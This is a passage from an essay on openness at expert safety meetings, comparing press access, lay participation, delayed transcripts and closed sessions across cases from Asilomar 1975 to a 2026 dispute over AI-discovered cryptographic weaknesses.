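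If publicity makes people hide their biases, that could be useful at a safety meeting, where some of the experts may work for the companies under discussion. An engineer might hesitate to argue in public for a weak rule that suited his employer. Or he might find a more respectable argument for the same rule. The Federal Reserve studies cannot show which is more likely.

The studies also did not compare total secrecy with meetings that reporters attend. The Federal Reserve had published short accounts of its meetings, without names, since 1936, and it already published the votes. From 1993, members also expected a complete record, with their names on it, to be published five years after each meeting. Reporters in the room might inhibit people more than such a record does, because their stories can appear the next morning, or less, because they may quote only a few remarks.

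People do seem to hold back when they expect outsiders to read what they say, so the organisers who banned the media from the 2015 AI meeting in Puerto Rico had a point about candour. The evidence does not show that people's conclusions get worse, and the newest study suggests they get better. The evidence also does not show whether lay people should take part, since every speaker in these transcripts was a member of the committee or its staff.

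### Delayed release

A delayed transcript preserves the full record, including who said what. Historians can use it, and so can anyone who wants to know whether a particular expert gave good advice. The delay also gives sensitive information time to become harmless.

Releasing transcripts after a delay does not preserve spontaneity very well. The Federal Reserve's members changed their behaviour even with a five-year wait. Delay also removes the chance to object in time, as even the short embargo at Asilomar did for the interim rules of 1975. A regulator could solve the second problem by publishing the transcript soon after the meeting and agreeing not to act on the advice until some weeks later. But speakers would then have even more reason to be careful than Greenspan's colleagues had.

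### Unattributed minutes

Minutes without names can preserve the arguments and show how divided a group was, while protecting anyone who asked a foolish question. The Federal Reserve had something close to this before 1993, when its members challenged Greenspan more readily. Such minutes can still be informative, and financial markets have reacted immediately when the Federal Reserve's minutes revealed doubts that did not appear in the votes.

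When minutes omit names, outsiders can't tell whether speakers have an interest in what they argue for. They might read that "some participants" thought a test unnecessary without learning that all of them worked for the firms that would have to pay for it. Minutes could give the speaker's type of employer instead of a name, though at a small meeting that might still identify the speaker. Readers also have to trust whoever writes the summary, which is a good reason to let dissenters check it before publication.

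### Open and closed sessions

The Bank of England divides its interest-rate discussions in a way that Hansen and his colleagues recommend. When they wrote, its committee usually spent one day in free debate and a second day reading prepared statements. In 2015 the Bank promised to publish transcripts of the second day after eight years, but not of the first. This arrangement should let members keep asking questions and raising half-formed ideas on the first day, while still rewarding those who prepare a careful case for the second.

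Congress chose a different division for the National Academy of Sciences, which has to open the sessions where it gathers evidence. Members of a safety meeting could combine the two approaches by hearing evidence in public, debating in private, and then explaining their positions and voting in public. If some of the evidence was dangerous, the organisers could close that session and leave the other evidence sessions open.

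The drawback is that participants may settle everything in private and use the last session to perform an agreement already reached. Viewers could not have told from the AI commission's unanimous vote whether this had happened. Unattributed minutes of the private debate would help, especially if they listed the failed proposals and how many people had supported each.

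## The arguments tested against the cases

Organisers can open some sessions and close others, so it is more useful to ask which arguments apply to each part of a meeting than whether to open all of it. The cases so far provide a rough test.

| Meeting | Who took part | Terms for reporters | Reason given | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Asilomar, 1975 | About 140 scientists, four lawyers | 16 admitted, under embargo | Guests needed expertise or involvement | Interim US rules |
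| NIH hearing, 1976 | Advisers from many fields, members of the public | Free to report | To reduce tension and prepare a defence | Guidelines, with changes |
| Cambridge board, 1976 | Nine residents, mostly lay | Free to cover the council's hearings | The scientists disagreed | Research allowed, with extra precautions |
| Asilomar, 2010 | More than 175 people from many fields | Admitted, under embargo | Early reports might mislead | Statement in the organisers' name only |
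| Geneva, 2012 | 22 people, 12 from virus laboratories | Kept out, briefed at the end | Sensitive data | Advice to publish in full, after a delay |
| Puerto Rico, 2015 | AI developers and other specialists | Kept out | Candour | Open letter and research priorities |
| Washington, 2015 | Several hundred people, plus viewers online | Free to publish | A broad discussion | Call for "broad societal consensus" |
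| Harvard, 2016 | 130 to 150 specialists | Not invited, video later | A journal's rules, and candour | Published proposal, hostile coverage |
| Asilomar, 2017 | About 150 guests from many fields | None there, most talks posted later | Experts' meetings improve understanding | 23 principles |
| Bletchley Park, 2023 | About 150 officials, company staff, researchers and campaigners | Kept in another building | Small venue, guests with prior knowledge | Declaration by 28 countries and the EU |
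| Asilomar, 2025 | About 300 people, including campaigners and artists | Admitted, asked to wait | To correct earlier exclusions | 27 separate texts |

These cases can't show which arrangement works best, because the organisers chose each one to suit the problem. The quarrel over the bird flu data would probably have left people unhappy whether or not reporters attended the Geneva meeting. None of the expert meetings gave ordinary citizens a vote, so the evidence about decisions by lay people has to come from the Cambridge board and the citizens' panels.

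There are four main arguments for widening attendance and four against. Few of them apply equally to reporters and lay participants.

| Argument | Bears on reporters? | Bears on lay participants? | Where it is strongest |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| People who bear a risk should have a say | No | Yes | Decisions that take effect at once |
| Outsiders raise overlooked questions | Slightly | Yes | Setting the agenda |
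| Visible disagreement earns trust | Yes | Mainly as observers | Debates and votes |
| An independent record checks self-interest | Yes | No | Debates and votes |
| Privacy protects candour | Yes | Hardly, if they keep confidences | Early, exploratory debate |
| Some details are dangerous | Yes | Yes | Sessions on those details |
| Technical questions need competence | No | Yes | Estimates of risk |
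| A small group can agree early | Only if they publish at once | Yes | A temporary halt or interim rules |

In 1990 Daniel Fiorino, a policy adviser at the US Environmental Protection Agency, gave three reasons for involving lay people in decisions about environmental risk. His normative reason was that leaving such decisions to experts conflicts with democratic ideals. His substantive reason was that lay people's judgments about risk are as sound as experts', and sometimes sounder. His instrumental reason was that participation makes decisions more legitimate and leads to better results. All three are reasons for letting lay people take part in decisions, so admitting reporters to a meeting would not directly satisfy any of them.

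### A say for people who bear the risk

Few people would defend imposing a serious risk on others without giving them any say. But that principle justifies seats at an expert meeting only if the meeting makes the decision, and defenders of closed meetings answer that experts usually just advise elected bodies, which decide later. A legislature also has a better claim to speak for the public than 15 people drawn by lot, who could influence the advice when their neighbours could not.

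The strength of this answer depends on what happens after the meeting. It fits the 2010 geoengineering conference, whose principles bound nobody, but it fits the 1975 conference badly. The 1975 statement was only advice, but Dworkin pointed out that the government had paid for the conference and intended to act on its conclusions, and the NIH adopted them as interim rules the next day. When officials act that fast, anyone consulted later is in effect being asked whether to reverse a decision already made.

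Sheila Jasanoff, a scholar of science and law, Benjamin Hurlbut and Krishanu Saha raised a harder problem in a 2015 essay for Issues in Science and Technology. Even if elected bodies decide later, experts may already have settled what the decision is about. The scientists at Asilomar did not consider the deliberate release of altered organisms, because they felt unable to assess the risks reliably. The US government later approved the release of genetically modified crops with little further deliberation or public notice. Campaigners had to sue to make officials follow existing law, including the requirement for environmental impact statements.

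The example is weaker evidence than they suggest, because the scientists' silence on deliberate release did not stop officials from considering it. The NIH took up the question in 1976 and prohibited such releases, and the government later chose to approve some. Still, officials can easily neglect a question that the experts skipped, and a say in the final decision is worth less if nobody has raised the question.

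Who should have a say depends on who bears the risk. If a laboratory might release a germ that spreads poorly, the laboratory's technicians and neighbours have the best claim. If the germ could cause a pandemic, almost everyone is at risk, and choosing attendees by lot makes more sense than reserving seats for the neighbours.

Campaign groups are a doubtful substitute for either. The year before he gave his three reasons, Fiorino noted in *Environmental Risk and Democratic Process* that organised groups or professionals usually stand in for the public in national decisions about risk. He thought the American participation movement of the 1960s and 1970s had encouraged this and "substituted litigation for discussion". The groups have often been effective, as the lawsuits over crops showed, but winning a lawsuit for the neighbours does not give them a chance to speak.

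### Questions that experts overlook

Jasanoff and her colleagues criticise the scientists at the 1975 meeting mainly for the questions they left out. The organisers excluded biological weapons and ethics from the agenda. Nobody discussed how a small experiment differs from industrial production, who would own the results, or what would happen to farmers and consumers. The participants treated the danger as an accidental escape, so their remedy was containment. Jasanoff and her colleagues argue that once experts have narrowed the subject to the risks they know best, everyone else has to defer to them, and an outsider who raises a different worry appears not to understand the science.

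Some of the cases support the argument that newcomers catch questions the experts overlook. The lawyers at Asilomar raised liability, which had barely occurred to the biologists, and in 2010 the social scientists questioned small field tests that many climate scientists thought existing rules could handle. But these newcomers were also experts, so an organiser who wants to catch overlooked questions could invite more kinds of specialist. Lay people have a mixed record. The Australian jurors mostly agreed with what scientific and policy bodies had already written, and the Swiss panel said little about the danger that dominated the meeting at Bletchley Park.

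Fiorino would reply that lay people judge different things. They care whether a risk is shared fairly, whether the people exposed can control it, and whether the institution in charge deserves their trust. An epidemiologist can estimate how many neighbours might fall ill, but has no special authority on whether they should accept that chance for a discovery that will mostly benefit somebody else.

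One such question is whether to do the research at all. Jasanoff and her colleagues give the example of Germany's national Ethics Council, which in 2011 considered whether doctors should test embryos for genetic disease before implanting them. Eleven members wanted a complete ban, 13 would allow the tests under strict conditions, and parliament followed the majority. Refusal was a real option for the council, which it had not been at Asilomar. But the council was an appointed body, not a lay panel, so the example also suggests that a well-chosen group of specialists can consider refusal.

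Lay people can affect the questions only if they arrive before the organisers have fixed the agenda. Seats on the last day, or on a jury whose question is already written, give them little influence over what is asked. Jasanoff and her colleagues criticise citizens' juries for this reason. They call such exercises "one-shot consultations" on narrowly defined terms, and say they also fail to reach the poor and socially excluded in a meaningful way. They prefer an approach the US National Research Council proposed in 1996, in which people revisit the original questions as experience accumulates.

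Saha and colleagues later suggested a global observatory for gene editing to widen and strengthen the discussion rather than supply policy advice. It might well improve the debate over several years, but it would be less help to an official who has to decide within days whether a laboratory may restart an experiment.

### Trust from visible disagreement

Berg believed that admitting reporters in 1975 had increased the public's trust, and Fiorino's instrumental reason for participation is similar. On this view, people will accept a decision more readily if they can see that the experts argued honestly before they agreed.

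People who watch experts argue may simply pick a side. Fiorino describes two disputes studied by the sociologist Dorothy Nelkin, one about a nuclear power plant in upstate New York and the other about a new runway at Boston's airport. Technical advice clarified the choices, but the experts' disagreement also stirred up political activity. People judged an expert's credibility less by competence than by the position the expert supported. News coverage of a heated safety meeting could affect the public in the same way.

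Hiding disagreement is also risky, because participants talk. In 2012 outsiders learned from a leaked letter that Michael Osterholm objected to the biosecurity board's meeting, which gave them reason to wonder what else had happened. If they had read about the argument as it happened, they would at least have seen the replies to his objections.

There is little evidence that openness creates lasting trust. Jasanoff and her colleagues say that Asilomar did not secure the public's trust, and they reject the absence of restrictive national laws, which Berg and Singer counted as a success, as a measure of it. They say scientists had to keep working for trust over the following decades. James Watson, the first head of the Human Genome Project, set aside money for research on its ethical and social effects. He explained that critics might otherwise use a delay in doing so as false evidence that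 he was "a closet eugenicist". Around the turn of the century, stem cell researchers accepted new oversight committees, partly to keep Congress from stepping in.

The best example of earned trust is George Wald's praise for the Cambridge board after it decided against him. He praised its months of study and its judgement, and the presence of reporters at Asilomar could not have provided either.

Trust may be the wrong aim for open meetings. If a meeting goes badly, an accurate report of it should reduce public trust. Openness lets outsiders find out whether their trust is justified, so organisers who promise that it will raise public confidence may be disappointed.

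### A record that the organisers don't control

Experts often have something to gain from the rules they recommend. This is the best argument for admitting reporters, though Fiorino did not list it as a reason for participation. At Asilomar, by Dworkin's account, speakers repeatedly said it was crucial to avoid outside control, even though the chairs put off nearly every other question about policy. A reader who knows this can better judge the meeting's final statement.

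Organisers do not always give a reliable or complete account of their own meetings, as the disputed "consensus" of 2010 and the missing vote counts of 2017 showed.

Reporters can fail at this job too, since many depend on the scientists they cover. A full transcript contains more than any news story, and a video also captures the tone. If organisers publish either, along with everyone's financial interests, a reporter in the room may seem unnecessary.

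But organisers can delay a video or keep cameras out of the working groups where most of the arguing happens. Reporters can also ask a specialist who isn't at the meeting whether a claim is true. Several reporters from different publications, bound only by an ordinary embargo, are probably a better check than one film made by the organisers. A transcript is still a useful addition because it lets historians and critics check the reporters.

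Neither kind of record removes the conflict of interest. The usual remedies are disclosure, a better mix of voters, and a separate body that makes the final decision.

### Candour in private

The Federal Reserve's transcripts suggest that an audience makes people more careful, though not that it makes their advice worse.

A closed working session is easier to defend than a closed conference, because candour matters most while people are still thinking aloud. A researcher may want to ask whether an accident in her own laboratory was serious, or try out an argument she expects to abandon. By the time she presents finished results or votes on a recommendation, she has had a chance to form a view, and outsiders have more reason to know it.

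This argument gives hardly any reason to exclude lay participants. A citizen can promise not to repeat a remark as easily as a virologist can, and won't later review the experts' grant applications. It's also hard to see why experts would feel more foolish explaining a doubt to someone without training than to a rival.

Lay people may also need privacy. According to Fiorino, the physicist Harvey Brooks wanted bodies that would let representatives of the public immerse themselves in an issue while protecting them from lobbyists and the media. Brooks considered citizens' juries a promising model for this reason. So an organiser could keep reporters out of a discussion to encourage candour and still include ordinary citizens.

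### Dangerous details and the cryptography dispute

Secrecy is easiest to justify when publishing a detail would help an attacker before anyone could prepare a defence. A dispute in December 2026 about cryptography, the mathematics that keeps online messages and payments private, shows how far this justification extends. The people involved had to make the same choices as the WHO in 2012 about what to withhold and from whom, although the dispute did not arise from a conference.

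On 5 December Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) issued a joint statement about weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. Researchers at the two companies had found the weaknesses separately while testing unreleased AI models. The companies said the weaknesses were not an immediate threat to the public and did not affect the US government's newer "post-quantum" standards, which are meant to withstand quantum computers. They had restricted access to the findings and would not publish their methods or the exact dates of the discoveries. They had also consulted the government closely about "what to disclose and when".

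The companies had a good reason to withhold the methods, because replacing cryptography takes time. They had brought forward their own move to the new standards by several years and still did not expect to finish it until the first half of 2027. Anthropic had been more open when less was at stake. In July 2026 it published *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude*, which described attacks on HAWK, a digital signature scheme, and on a simplified version of AES, a widely used cipher. Neither attack affected any system in use.

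The MIT cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser (2026) made the case for careful disclosure a day before the joint statement, in *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography*. She called it essential when a discovery could threaten systems in use, particularly if people needed time to assess and fix the problem. But she opposed slowing the research itself. Modern cryptography is strong largely because researchers have spent decades openly trying to break it and reviewing one another's work. She also argued that no one can assume a mathematical discovery will stay inside one country or a few AI laboratories. Goldwasser co-founded a company that sells encryption products, so she has a commercial interest in the field, but the companies cited her argument with approval and seem to agree with most of it.

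According to VandeHei (2026), in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, the companies' reports alarmed the National Security Agency (NSA), the US code-breaking agency, and the administration privately asked the companies to pause the work. He could not establish whether they all paused. He likened the agency's wider scrutiny of unreleased models to "a secret regulatory regime", but thought the government was acting sensibly. According to Barrett (2026), in *NSA says it isn't slowing AI*, the NSA has since disputed the reports that it asked for a pause.

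The secrecy also left people guessing about how serious the problem was. The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always* (2026) compares two official notices from 2 December. In one, the NSA, writing alone, called the discoveries "a significant threat" to systems that protect sensitive information. In the other, the NSA and two other federal bodies found no immediate and widespread threat. Both can be true, but Reuters could not immediately reconcile them. The companies had not named the affected algorithms, so bitcoin owners, for example, could not tell whether the weaknesses extended to the mathematics that protects their coins. In *AI Makes Breakthroughs in Cryptography* (2026), the blogger Zvi describes several unfounded rumours and says that talk of AI having "cracked" encryption went beyond what anyone knew.

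Naming the algorithms might have reduced the confusion, but it would also have told attackers where to look. Outsiders cannot judge that trade-off without the secret information. A few independent cryptographers could study the findings in confidence and publish only their opinion of how urgent the problem is. The companies did not mention any such reviewers in their statement, though Goldwasser had called for closer coordination with cryptographic researchers as well as the security agencies.

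None of this would justify keeping the rest of the matter private. People don't need to see the mathematics to discuss whether an agency should be able to ask for a pause, who should review the request and when the findings should come out. The organisers of a safety meeting could likewise close only the session on dangerous methods, and keep out reporters, lay people and any specialists who don't need the details.

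### Competence, and where participation should stop

Lay people should not vote on whether a virus can spread through the air, because 15 citizens outvoting three virologists would not change how it spreads. Advocates of wider participation mostly accept this, but they rarely explain where the public's role should end.

In *The Third Wave of Science Studies* (2002), the sociologists Harry Collins and Robert Evans tried to define who should take part in technical decisions. Other scholars had shown that scientific advice often rests on social and political assumptions, and had called for wider participation. Collins and Evans worried that this left no reason to stop short of including everyone, which they called the problem of extension. They proposed separating expertise from political rights. In their view, anyone with relevant expertise should contribute to a technical judgement, with or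 without formal qualifications, while all citizens have a right, as citizens, to a say in the political side of a decision.

They distinguished two main kinds of expertise. People with contributory expertise know enough to advance a field through their own work. People with interactional expertise can discuss the field intelligently with those who do the work, but could not do it themselves. A good specialist reporter or a well-prepared campaigner might have interactional expertise.

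Collins and Evans re-examined the case of sheep farmers in Cumbria, in northern England, where fallout from the 1986 Chernobyl accident contaminated the hills. The farmers knew how their sheep grazed and how the land behaved, and government scientists made mistakes by ignoring them. Collins and Evans concluded that the scientists should have listened because the farmers were experts on part of the problem. That reason did not apply to a London resident with no experience of hill farming.

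Experts can fail the same test. Most of the biologists at Asilomar were not experts on whether altered bacteria would spread. A laboratory technician who knew how often people spilled things might have contributed more to that question than some of the professors. Applied this way, the argument from competence is a reason to check whether each guest has relevant experience, which scientific fame does not reliably indicate.

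Its main weakness is that technical and political questions are hard to separate. Brooks considered disputes of this kind "inherently value-laden". He rejected approaches like the proposed "science court", which would settle the technical part separately, and wanted experts and generalists to keep talking to each other. The Environmental Protection Agency distinguished between assessing a risk and deciding what to do about it, but acknowledged that scientists' assumptions could greatly affect the assessment. In Cambridge, scientists could measure how rarely a weakened bacterium would survive outside the laboratory, but the board was entitled to an opinion on whether one chance in 100 million was low enough.

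The line between estimating a risk and judging how much is acceptable is blurred, but it still helps organisers decide who votes on what. Lay participants can question the assumptions behind an estimate, and ask why the experts disagree, without voting on the number. They can then vote on how much risk is acceptable. The Cambridge board and the later panels suggest that ordinary people can do both if they have enough time. Brooks was more cautious and would have turned to the public only when "appeal from the experts becomes necessary".

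Reporters don't make decisions at these meetings, so a lack of expertise is not a reason to exclude them. Organizers still have reason to prefer reporters who understand the subject, though those reporters may also be the closest to their sources.

### Agreement before positions harden

Berg thought the 1975 scientists had succeeded partly because they settled the matter quickly, before an "entrenched, intransigent and chronic opposition" could develop. The participants had different views but shared an interest in letting the research continue and in not leaving the rules to others. The conferences of 2010 and 2025 support one of his points, that a more varied group finds it harder to agree.

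But an early agreement among similar people may only postpone the argument. Cambridge halted some of the research 17 months after Asilomar, and federal officials spent years revising the rules, so the issue was not settled in February 1975. Jasanoff and her colleagues go further and treat the long fight over genetically modified crops as the public reopening everything Asilomar had left out. They mention wrecked field trials, consumer boycotts and a case at the World Trade Organization.

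This probably gives the conference too much importance. Food companies, trade rules and national governments did more to shape that fight than a three-day meeting about laboratory safety, and a few lay members in 1975 probably would not have foreseen it. Dworkin's more limited objection is easier to accept. A traditional town meeting drew its authority from real consensus among the residents, and society had no such consensus about the new genetics. He therefore thought it would be a serious mistake to give an expert meeting legal power, even if every expert attended and agreed.

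Speed is most useful when a small group proposes something temporary. The pause that Berg's committee requested in 1974 gave others time to object or improve on the plan, and the Napa group of 2015 asked for a bigger meeting. If either group had needed to recruit a balanced panel first, it might have lost months while researchers went ahead. The need for speed does not justify letting a small group write permanent rules, and it justifies keeping reporters waiting for a few days at most.

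Berg doubted that his model would work for disputes about values. By 2004, people were calling for new Asilomar conferences on embryonic stem cells, gene therapy and modified crops. He expected such a meeting to be "doomed to acrimony and policy stagnation". The participants in 1975 could compromise because they all wanted the research to continue. People who disagree on religious or moral grounds about using an embryo have little reason to compromise. He thought only politics, with majority rule, could settle such disputes.

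Jasanoff and her colleagues also thought the model was unsuitable for such questions, but they wanted a much wider discussion before anyone decided. Berg had little hope that discussion would produce agreement. Both could be right, because a full public debate may still have to end in a vote. If the disagreement is about values, neither more lay seats at an expert meeting nor a better list of experts will resolve it.
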